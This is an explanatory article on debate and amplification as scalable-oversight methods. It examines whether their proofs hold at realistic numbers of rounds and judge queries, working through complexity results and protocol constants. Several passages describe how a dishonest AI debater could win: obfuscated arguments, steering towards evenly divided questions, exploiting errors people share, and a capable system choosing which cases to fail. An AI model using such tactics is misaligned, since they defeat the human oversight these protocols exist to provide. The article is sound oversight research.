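# Do the safety guarantees for debate and amplification hold at realistic numbers of rounds?

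## Debate, amplification and what their guarantees say

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge with far less time or ability decides who wins. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes those to copies of an AI system and combines the replies. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018, and theorists have since proved many results, particularly about debate. Most of the proofs assume that the debaters play as well as possible, and many allow as many rounds, or as much computation or training, as the proof requires. Anyone who wants to use the methods needs to know how far those guarantees still hold at sizes that a laboratory could run.

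### Why answers that are hard to check are a training problem

Machine-learning systems improve through feedback on which answers are good and which are bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that feedback can come from. A program can score a board game, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car was driving well. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, are too large for a single person to do or to understand well enough to grade the result. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale". For them, designers tend to use a measurable proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard on that proxy may learn to keep up false appearances.

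*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example, in which an AI agent delivers a complete study in quantitative social science, with code. The agent made many choices that could reasonably have gone otherwise, and it may have computed hundreds of subgroup statistics and written up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the study very difficult to judge directly. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback when the people giving it have limited skill and time.

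### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic debate game. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's win is the other's loss.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Neither of them lists everything relevant to the choice (beaches, the season, Hawaii). The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate can be short because it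 follows only one path through it. Whether that path leads to the truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question for each setting.

Later theorists mostly study a more rigid version. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, she breaks that one up, and so on until the judge rules on a single small claim. The number of subclaims at each split is the width, q, and the number of successive splits is the depth, d. With a width of 10 and a depth of 3, the judge rules on only one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom of the tree.

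### How amplification alternates with distillation

Christiano et al. start with a human expert and a model that at first answers at random. In the amplification step, the expert takes a question, asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, and composes an answer from the replies. In the distillation step, the model learns to reproduce the expert's composed answers directly. The improved model then helps the expert answer harder questions.

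One of their toy tasks illustrates the alternation. The model must work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 64 times to a list of 64 items. Suppose the expert can only look up a single shuffle. The model first learns to answer for one shuffle. The expert can then answer for two by asking the model twice, and the model learns to answer for two directly. Repeating this extends the model to four, eight, 16, 32 and 64 shuffles, so six doublings cover the whole task. (The implementation ran both steps in parallel and used a hand-written program as the expert.) Across five such tasks, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. These problems have a known, clean decomposition, and they state explicitly that the results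 do not show whether people can decompose messy real ones.

The idealised end point of amplification is called HCH, a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Debate and amplification both work through trees of smaller questions, but they use depth differently. If a person can compare two holiday destinations, a debate can find the best of 1,000 with two statements, because one debater, Alice, names a place and the other, Bob, only has to name a better one. An amplification tree built from pairwise comparisons needs about ten levels.

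### The terms of a proof

In experiments, the judge is a person or a model standing in for one, but in most of the proofs it is an oracle, a black box that answers questions with yes or no. The debaters and the verifier (the procedure that declares the winner) can query the oracle but cannot inspect how it works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats a debater's query as the model's own prediction of what a human would say, which takes no human time, and a verifier's query as a question to an actual human rater. The number of verifier queries, also called judge queries, therefore measures how much human judgement a debate requires.

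A correctness proof must show completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a correct answer wins, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent. When the judge's replies involve chance, the proof guarantees each only with some probability. In one theorem from Brown-Cohen et al., the verifier accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5.

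The proofs also differ in how strong a strategy they show honesty to be. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does, so Bob can follow one fixed recipe against every possible Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result about an earlier protocol. That result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other gives the best reply to it. For every Alice there is a Bob who does well, but the proof constructs him by running Alice repeatedly, so his strategy can be constructed only after hers is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move has a reply that beats it, but no single move beats all the others. The weaker result also holds on average over a set of questions, whereas Li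 and colleagues' result holds for each question separately.

### Big-O notation and the constants it hides

Nearly all these results use big-O notation. Saying that a quantity is O(n²) means there is some constant C such that, for all large enough n, the quantity stays below C times n². The notation describes how fast the quantity can grow but omits C, which can be enormous.

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, has a version for judges whose answers vary. It relies on cross-examination, which means questioning an independent copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. The theorem bounds the number of judge queries by O(K²), where K measures how strongly a small shift in the judge's probabilities can move the final answer, but the constant factor is large. To settle a disputed judgement, the protocol as written samples the judge 192 × (150K)²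 × log 100 times. With the natural logarithm, that is about 19.9 million samples at K = 1 and about 80 million at K = 2.

The theorem is still true, and it is still interesting because the figure does not rise with the length of the computation under dispute. 20 million is a real reduction for an argument with a billion human-judged steps, but for one with 10,000 steps, asking people about every step would take far less work. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the authors tell readers to trust those if in doubt.

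### What an asymptotic guarantee is

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made asymptotic guarantees central to the research agenda it published in May 2025. The team defines an asymptotic guarantee as a proof that a process will meet some specification if it gets "enough resources", such as good human data, training time and neural network capacity. It wants such proofs because tests on current models may provide too little evidence about the safety of much more capable ones, and full formal verification, a mathematical proof about the finished system, may be too hard.

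The institute says a guarantee also needs separate evidence that training converges on the behaviour in the proof. Even with that evidence, the guarantee would usually leave room for failure in a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory assumes these failures are scattered at random, but a sufficiently advanced system might choose which cases to fail on. In 2025 the team also thought the guarantee for debate could not be achieved until someone dealt with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

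Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use the same term for an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. Their definition depends on the result of training instead of the resources used, so a developer could use a great deal of resources and still not reach the high performance that the argument assumes.

### Seven quantities that pass for "rounds" or "steps"

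"Enough resources" is vague unless the resource is specified. The literature uses "round" and "step" for several different things, and even the ordinary meaning of "round" varies. Irving and colleagues count each statement as a round, while the 2023 definition counts one message from each side as a round. The table uses the 2023 definition.

| Quantity | One unit | How the theory treats it |
|---|---|---|
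| Rounds | One exchange of messages between the debaters | Finite for each problem; may grow with problem size |
| Recursion depth (d) | One split of a claim into subclaims | Typically grows like the logarithm of problem size |
| Transcript length (T) | One step of the fully written-out argument or computation | A property of the problem; grows with its size |
| Repetitions | One complete debate, run again on the same question | Can grow without limit while the question stays fixed |
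| Judge queries | One question put to the judge | Constant as T grows in some protocols |
| Amplify-and-distil iterations | One turn of amplifying and retraining | Grows towards HCH as an ideal; no convergence theorem in the 2018 paper |
| Training steps | One update of the model | Debate theorems assume enough of them to reach good play |

Debate protocols can need very different numbers of rounds for the same problem, such as checking a computation of a million steps. In one protocol from Brown-Cohen et al., Alice states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on ever smaller pieces, which takes about 20 rounds. A second protocol, with cross-examination, needs a single exchange in which Alice writes out the entire transcript and Bob points to one mistake. The protocol for judges whose answers vary goes through the transcript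 in order and takes up to a million rounds. A round count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the protocol, and it is a poor guide to how much human judgement a debate will use.

### A growing problem is not an endless debate

Most debate theorems show that, for each problem size, some finite number of rounds is enough under good play, and how that number grows as problems get larger. Such an asymptotic result does not imply that the answer to a given question keeps improving as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

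The halving protocol takes about ten rounds to reduce a disputed computation of 1,000 steps to a single step, which the judge checks. An eleventh round would have nothing left to divide. A million steps take about 20 rounds. In the theorem, the size of the problem goes to infinity, and the number of rounds grows with it at a known rate. Similarly, in the original result of Irving and colleagues, that debate can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question. In their analysis, extra rounds widen the range of questions that debate can handle but do not improve the answer to a question already within range. Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025 and is described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in a revised 2026 paper, also has a guarantee for each finite depth and width.

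The main exception is repetition, where the question stays fixed while the number of debates grows. If the honest side wins 60% of debates, a majority vote over roughly 130 independent debates on the same question is right about 99% of the time, and the error approaches zero as more debates are added. Amplification has a natural limit in the number of iterations, and learning theory takes one in training steps or data, but neither is a limit in the number of rounds.

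An experimenter who adds rounds but keeps the questions the same is therefore not testing the usual theorem, which would call for harder questions along with longer debates. The experiment can still be worth running, because Irving and colleagues require in practice that the number of statements stay reasonably low and that further argument after the last one would not change the judge's mind. In their view, debate is not working if each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end. They propose to check this by asking judges for their opinion at several points during a debate. No theorem guarantees that human judges' opinions will settle.

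## How many rounds a debate needs

The number of rounds a debate needs depends on the question's structure. Irving and colleagues worked this out for an idealised debate in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program reads the question and the debaters' statements, then outputs true or false. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may use unlimited computation.

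### A debate as a chain of choices

If nobody makes a statement, the judge can answer only the questions in the class P, which a polynomial-time program can decide unaided. One statement from Alice lets the judge check claims of the form "there is an x such that the judge accepts", which make up the class NP. For example, if Alice claims that a 600-digit number has a factor with fewer than 100 digits, she can name the factor, and the judge only has to divide.

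A second statement lets Bob reply. Suppose Alice claims that some smaller circuit does the same job as a given electronic circuit. She shows the smaller circuit, and Bob wins if he names an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. The judge checks by running both circuits on that input. A circuit with 100 input wires has 2^100 possible inputs, too many to try, so the judge relies on Bob to find one where the outputs differ, if it exists. Alice's claim now has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain.

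| Statements | What Alice claims | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge accepts | P |
| 1 | There is an x such that the judge accepts | NP |
| 2 | There is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts | Σ₂P |
| n, fixed in advance | The same, with n alternating choices | ΣₙP |
| Polynomial in the question's length | The same, with a chain that lengthens with the question | PSPACE |

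Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Each exchange consists of two statements, so k exchanges correspond to level 2k. Complexity theorists generally expect every level to contain questions that the level below lacks, but nobody has proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P.

A formula with three one-bit variables is small enough to play by hand. Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which both at least one of x and y is 1 and z differs from y. Alice picks x, Bob picks y, Alice picks z, and the judge checks only the resulting combination. If Alice picks x = 0, Bob can pick y = 0 and the first condition fails. If she picks x = 1, the first condition holds for either y, and she can satisfy the second by picking the z opposite to Bob's y. Alice therefore has a winning strategy and her claim is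 true, even though only three of the eight combinations of bits satisfy both conditions.

If the debate is cut to two statements by making Alice announce z along with x, Bob can set y equal to z and win. The verdict on the original claim is then wrong even though both debaters played perfectly, because the shorter game tests a different claim. The debate could also stop after Bob's move, leaving the judge to work out whether a good z remains. That is easy when z is one bit, but if z were 200 bits long, the judge might have to search through 2^200 possibilities.

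### Why polynomially many statements reach PSPACE

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can decide using an amount of memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it runs. Debates of polynomial length can settle only questions in this class, because a computer can work through all the possible debates one branch at a time and reuse its memory. It never needs to store much more than a single debate.

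The other direction is harder because it requires turning every PSPACE computation into a debate. Lecture slides from the University of Washington sketch the textbook proof as a game. In each round, one player names the state of the computer halfway through the computation, and the other player chooses which half to challenge. A computer with S bits of memory has roughly 2^S possible states, so within about that many steps it must either halt or start repeating itself. About S halvings therefore reduce the dispute to a single step, so the number of rounds grows only with the memory, even when the running time is exponential.

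The result is much older than the proposal to supervise AI with debates. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, trace it to a 1981 article by Chandra and colleagues on two-player games in which both players see everything.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. A small version uses the numbers from 0 to 15, which include six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She has to divide her total between 0–7 and 8–15, and because the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too. She says four and three, but the true counts are four and two, so Bob picks 8–15. She puts one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob picks 12–15. She puts one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob picks 14–15. She then has to say which of those two numbers is prime, and she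 says 15. The judge divides 15 by three, and Bob wins. The game took four rounds for 16 numbers, and the judge had to check only a few sums and one number. For the primes below 2^100, the same game takes 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues point out that debating a claim about the mean of a large data set leads to smaller and smaller subsets, so the length of the debate grows at least with the logarithm of the amount of data. If each round splits the data in two, a million records need about 20 rounds.

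"AI safety via debate" calls its complexity results "analogies only" and says practical machine learning is unlikely to solve everything in PSPACE. It concludes that, at least in theory, debate could be limited only by the capacity of the models and our ability to train them, and not by the weakness of the supervisor. Its evidence from actual play was limited to informal trials with people and a small image-classification experiment with a machine judge.

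Extra rounds may also make a human judge less reliable, which the theorem doesn't account for. Irving and his co-authors imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge if each statement has polynomial length, but they suspect that real people with this limit would be weaker judges or make more mistakes.

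### Halving a computation of a million steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the midpoint game into a protocol and state the resources it needs. Both debaters know the program and its input, and Alice claims that the program outputs "yes" after T steps. Her midpoint statement in each round is a complete snapshot of the program's memory. The last halving leaves two snapshots one step apart, and the judge checks that step. If the step is a human judgement, checking it requires asking a person one question.

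The correctness proof has two cases. If Alice's claim is true, she can run the program once and report the true snapshot every time, so Bob has no error to find. If her claim is false, at least one half must also be false, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. Bob has run the program too, so he can pick a false half each time until only a single false step remains, which the judge can check.

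A computation of 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576, goes as follows. The last column assumes that a person needs one minute to check a step.

| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | about 17,500 hours |
| 5 | 32,768 | about 546 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 17 hours |
| 15 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 minute |

Five rounds narrow the dispute to about 3% of the computation. The judge must now assess a claim that the program gets from one snapshot to another in 32,768 steps, and the guarantee depends on whether the judge can run those steps. If so, completeness and soundness both hold in full. If not, the proof gives the judge no way to tell who is honest, because Bob has only chosen between "first half" and "second half" five times, and he could have made the same choices if he were bluffing. A judge who then tosses a coin will be right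 half the time, which is no better than having no debate.

Spot checks don't help much either. If Alice writes out all 32,768 steps and hides one error among them, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the error about 0.3% of the time.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the debate has enough rounds. A judge who can check J steps needs log₂(T/J) rounds, rounded up, to oversee a computation of T steps. For J = 1,024, a computation of 2^20 steps needs 10 rounds, and one of 2^30 steps, about a billion, needs 20. Each extra round doubles the length of computation that the same judge can oversee, so long computations need relatively few rounds.

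Longer messages can also replace rounds. The argument works just as well if Alice states 31 intermediate snapshots, dividing the disputed stretch into 32 pieces, and Bob picks one piece. Because 32^4 = 2^20, this version needs only four rounds. But Alice has to state 124 snapshots, compared with 20 in the halving version, and the judge has to check that each is well formed. Counting only rounds, or only the steps that the judge checks, would leave out this work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the judge's time for the halving version, O(S log T), includes it, with S now the size of a snapshot. If a snapshot were a 50-page working document, the judge would have 1,000 pages to check in the halving version and 6,200 in the four-round version.

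### Letting the debaters say that time is too short

Irving and colleagues propose a way to end a debate early without guessing the answer, which is that the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Their example is a debate of 100 moves about who wins a game of variable length. Alice says the game will last too long to resolve in 100 moves. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice has shown that the answer depends on lines of play too deep for this debate.

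Very long lines of argument matter only if they affect the answer. A short debate can still resolve a question that has them if one side can win without entering them. Similarly, professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10^47.

Five rounds are too few to settle a claim about the million-step computation if the judge can check only one step. Either debater could correctly say so, whether the claim is true or false, and the judge would avoid a wrong verdict but learn nothing about the claim. Irving and his co-authors see a related danger, that the best strategy might be to argue that nobody can ever know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater who should have pleaded ignorance and did not, if the opponent could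 not win by pointing it out.

### Few rounds can require enormous work

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much work the debaters have to do. In the halving protocol, Bob has to know which half contains the error in order to pick it, and the proof assumes that he finds out by running the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound each honest debater's work by O(T log T), where T is the number of steps in the program. This is trivial for a million steps of ordinary computing. But if every step is a model's prediction of a human judgement, one debate takes on the order of a million predictions.

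General PSPACE problems can require an infeasible amount of computation. A program with 100 bits of memory might run for about 2^100 steps, or 1.3 × 10^30. The debate would take only about 100 rounds, but a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run the program once. Shortcuts sometimes exist, but they can also become infeasible as the problem grows. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes below 2^n takes roughly 2^(n/2) operations. This is feasible for n = 100, at about 10^15 operations, but not for n = 200, at about 10^30. Increasing n from 100 to 200 only doubles the number of rounds but multiplies the number of operations by about 10^15.

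A Bob who cannot do this work may be sure that Alice is wrong and still not know which half to choose, which is why obfuscated arguments can succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by limiting the theorem to computations of polynomial length. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. This limit narrows the range of questions to those whose arguments a person could in principle check by reading the whole written record, whereas the 2018 theorem also covers computations whose record would be exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate model could have an efficient honest strategy without requiring a record of readable length.

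Halving also works only when the program does the same thing every time, which matters for any judge whose answers vary. Suppose each step includes a coin toss, and Alice reports 100 heads in a row. The whole sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob has no bad step to point to. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but they think real systems probably could not learn to play the resulting game, especially in a chaotic environment. The later protocol for varying judges avoids the problem by having both debaters contribute to each random choice, but it needs up to a million rounds instead of 20.

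### Compressing the rounds with algebra

Far fewer rounds can be enough with a different kind of judge. Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*, studied games in which a referee can toss coins and send each player private messages. In the one-round version, as Gutoski (2005) describes it in *Short Quantum Games*, the referee sends each player a question, both reply, and the referee decides. Feige and Kilian proved that this single round is enough for everything in PSPACE, with only a tiny chance of error, and that polynomially many rounds are enough for everything in EXP, the class of questions that a computer can decide in exponential time.

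The need for many rounds therefore comes partly from the rules of the 2018 game, in which both debaters see everything and the judge uses no randomness. Secrecy also matters, because polynomially many rounds reach only PSPACE if the referee's coin tosses are public, according to *Class Description*, a reference entry on these games. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, could not say whether a constant number of turns gives PSPACE, EXP or something between them, and *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) still lists the question as open for three or more turns.

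Feige and Kilian's method is a variant of arithmetisation, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. In the three-bit example above, "x or y is 1" becomes x + y − xy, and "z differs from y" becomes y + z − 2yz. Multiplying the two gives a polynomial that equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Unlike the formula, the polynomial can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, it equals 17 at x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4.

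Those extra values make lies easy to catch. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can agree at no more than ten points. If a player describes the wrong polynomial and the referee tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the referee misses the lie with probability at most one in 100,000. A random test can therefore partly replace Bob's search, in a debate, for the branch where Alice is wrong. In the one-round game, the referee sends both questions at once, so neither can depend on an earlier answer, and private random choices have to replace the back-and-forth.

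All of this requires the judge's rule to be available as a formula. A human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, comes with no formula to convert. People can answer questions about actual studies, but no question corresponds to setting x = 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the judge as a black box, and they point out that some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs become false when computations can query one. One of these is the theorem that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. They describe Feige and Kilian's techniques as "non-relativizing", meaning that the proof does not carry over when everyone can consult the same black box. The halving protocol does carry over, because it never uses the inner workings of a step and can put the last disputed step to the judge.

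Short debates are still possible with a human judge. The single-exchange protocol with cross-examination works with a black-box judge, but it saves rounds by making Alice's message as long as the computation. That length is manageable for a million steps but impossible for 2^100.

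## How many human judgements the proofs require

In the single-exchange protocol with cross-examination, the judge answers at most one question per debate, however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such protocols doubly efficient, because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. But the proof for this protocol assumes that everyone who is asked a question gives the same answer. When people's answers vary, the corresponding theorem requires millions of judgements instead of one.

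### One disputed step, one judgement

Once Alice has written out the whole computation, Bob names a step he disputes and the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If it does, Alice wins; otherwise, Bob wins.

Theorem 5.3 in the paper covers any yes-or-no question that a program can settle in T steps, some of which may be questions to the judge, each l bits long. Each honest debater needs O(T log T) time. The verifier needs O(l log T) time and asks the judge O(1) questions. The constant in the O(1) is 1, because a single step of the program contains at most one question. The verifier's time grows very slowly with T, since identifying one entry in a record of a million steps takes only about 20 bits.

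The proof is short. If Alice's answer is right, she can write the true record, and any step Bob names will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step in her record does not follow from the earlier ones, because otherwise the record would end in the right answer. Bob finds such a step by running the program himself.

The rules for cross-examination let the verifier read selected parts of the record instead of all of it, and let each side question separate copies of the debaters. A developer can create such a copy of a language model by deleting the earlier messages from its context. Suppose step 40 of a long calculation adds the numbers from steps 12 and 31, and Bob disputes it. If Alice could restate those numbers after hearing the objection, she could change one of them to make the sum work. A copy asked only for step 12 has no information about which change would help.

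People answer questions only while the debaters are being trained. The debate still runs in deployment, but without human feedback, and the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects. Training on 10,000 debates would take at most 10,000 judgements, at most one per debate, whether each record had 1,000 steps or a billion. The same bound holds if Alice has to propose the solution herself and then justify it, provided people could in principle check her whole justification.

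### When people give different answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a review of the evidence on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model such a judgement as asking a randomly chosen person.

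Alice therefore has to state a probability at each judgement. She might say that a person would call a particular study flawed with probability 0.75. The debaters then make a random draw to decide which answer goes into the record. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33. That is below 0.75, so the answer "flawed" goes into the record. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot rig the draw alone.

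Bob can accept Alice's probability or stop the debate and dispute it. If he stops it, the verifier puts the question to many people and compares the share who say "flawed" with Alice's 3/4. Bob wins if the gap is too large, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate without any human judgements.

### The constant K

The poll has to be precise because many small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up to a wrong conclusion. The precision needed depends on K, the program's Lipschitz constant. A program is K-Lipschitz if, for any two populations of judges whose probabilities of saying "yes" differ by at most ε on every question, the probabilities of its final answer differ by less than K × ε. In the caffeine review, if people became one percentage point more likely to call each study flawed, and this cut the chance of concluding "caffeine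 helps" by three points, K would have to be more than 3.

The conference version contrasts two ways of combining n yes-or-no answers. The mean is stable because it shifts by at most one percentage point if each answer does. The XOR, which records whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, is extremely fragile. With 100 answers that are each wrong 1% of the time, the XOR is wrong about 43% of the time. According to the paper, asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless.

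K never needs to be much larger than T, since T judgements that each shift by ε can change the program's probability of "yes" by at most T × ε. K must also be greater than 1/3 if a different population of judges would reverse the correct answer, because that probability would then have to fall from above 2/3 to below 1/3. The protocol takes K as known, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't estimate it for the caffeine review.

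### Twenty million judgements for one step

The protocol behind Theorem 6.2, the O(K²) bound, first sets a precision parameter d to 150K, rounded up. (This d is unrelated to the depth of a debate.) If Bob objects, the verifier collects r = 192 × d² × log 100 answers and rules against Alice if the poll result differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more.

For K = 1, d is 150 and r, the number of answers polled, is about 19.9 million. Alice's claimed probability of 3/4 is then accepted only if the poll result is between about 74.8% and 75.2%. At one minute per answer, checking this one step would take 166 people a year of full-time work.

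The paper's bound on polling error is looser than necessary. It limits the chance that a poll of N people misses the true share by s or more to 2 × exp(−s²N/3). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives 2 × exp(−2s²N), so a sixth as many answers are enough for the same reliability. The proof requires the poll to be accurate to within 1/(8d), or 1/1,200 for K = 1. Under Hoeffding's inequality, about 3.3 million answers are enough to limit the chance of a larger error to 2%, the level used in the proof, and about 3.8 million are enough for 1%.

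| K | Gap at which Alice loses (percentage points) | Answers in the printed protocol | Answers by Hoeffding, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 19.9 million | 3.8 million |
| 2 | 0.083 | 80 million | 15 million |
| 5 | 0.033 | 497 million | 95 million |
| 10 | 0.017 | 2 billion | 381 million |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 199 billion | 38 billion |

The factor of 150 is also larger than the proof needs. The protocol lets errors in Alice's probabilities shift the final answer by K/d, or 1/150, but the other inequalities in the proof allow a shift of 1/48. Setting d = 48K and using Hoeffding's inequality at 2% error reduces the number of judgements to about 340,000 for K = 1, with the guarantee unchanged. That is still close to three years of full-time work for one person. Better constants don't remove the factor of K², because a poll generally needs about 100 times as many answers to detect a gap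 ten times smaller.

The figure of 20 million comes from the printed protocol, and the theorem doesn't require it. The computer-checked proof, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, uses other constants. It also defines K for one question at a time, whereas the paper uses the worst case over all the questions a program might receive. A developer could then use smaller polls for questions whose answers are stable. In the code that Irving (2023) posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* when the formal proof came out, the verifier still acts only if Bob rejects one of Alice's probabilities.

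### When the debate saves any work

The alternative to a debate is to carry out the researcher's plan once with real people. This takes at most T judgements and gives the right answer more than 2/3 of the time, while the theorem guarantees only 3/5 for the debate. The debate saves human effort in the worst case only if T exceeds the number of answers in the poll.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the savings are real when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the printed constants, the square root of T must be at least about 4,460 times K. A plan with a billion judgements meets this condition if K is at most 7. A plan with a million judgements would need K below about 0.22, which is impossible if the judgements can reverse the answer.

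A majority vote of 101 people on a closely divided question has a K of about 8. The printed protocol would need about 1.3 billion answers to settle one disputed vote, while asking all 101 people would take 101 answers. If K is as large as T, settling a dispute takes about 20 million × T² answers, which is 20 trillion for a plan with 1,000 judgements (T = 1,000).

These figures are for a single debate in which Bob objects. If he objected in half of 10,000 training debates with K = 1, the polls would need about 100 billion answers. Developers might also want more certainty than 3/5. Irving explained in another thread that the exact figure doesn't matter as long as it is above 1/2. A majority vote needs roughly 130 debates to reach 99% certainty, and if Bob objected in all of them, the polls would collect about 2.6 billion answers with K = 1.

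At every judgement, the honest debater must also draw 192 × d² × log(100T) predictions of what a person would say. With K = 1 and a million judgements, that is about 80 million predictions per judgement and 80 trillion in total. The protocol can also run for as many rounds as the computation has steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that the information a debate conveys beyond its verdict can grow linearly with the number of rounds, even when the verdict is correct.

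In their conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said that debate needs "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of human judgements, because human judgement is expensive. Their informal version of the theorem then gave the number as O(1), without mentioning K.

### Why close calls are expensive

The polls are so large because the verifier has to measure a probability very precisely. A developer could avoid this by defining the right answer at each step as whatever most people would say. Each step would then have a fixed answer, and Theorem 5.3 would apply. If at least 90% of people agreed on every question, a majority vote among five people would settle the disputed step correctly about 99% of the time.

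This works badly when people are evenly divided on a question. Finding out whether 51% or 49% of people would say "yes", with a 1% chance of error, takes about 13,500 answers. A debater who expects to lose could try to steer the argument towards such a question. Using majority answers can also change the conclusion. If 40% of people would call each of 40 studies flawed, the original plan would discard 16 on average, while the majority version would keep all 40.

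More answers don't help if people share the same mistake. If most people overlook a particular statistical error, the majority answer in a poll of 20 million will miss it too. In the same talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this kind of bias as a topic for future work, since debaters may learn to exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. The paper also leaves open whether debate could tolerate a judge who is wrong on a limited set of questions. Such errors are hard to avoid in practice, because developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgements from a limited sample. The model could answer 20 million questions, but the guarantee would then apply to the model's judgements, including any wrong ones.

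### Reading 33 bits of a billion-gate computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work in bits instead. Their debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that the judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. They study problems that can be solved by a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

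The proof uses cross-examination again. Alice, who argues that the circuit outputs 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob replies with the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or of the final gate if Alice has given it the value 1. That number takes 30 bits for a billion gates. The verifier reads those 30 bits, then the gate's value and its two inputs. Alice loses if, for example, she has written that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 1.

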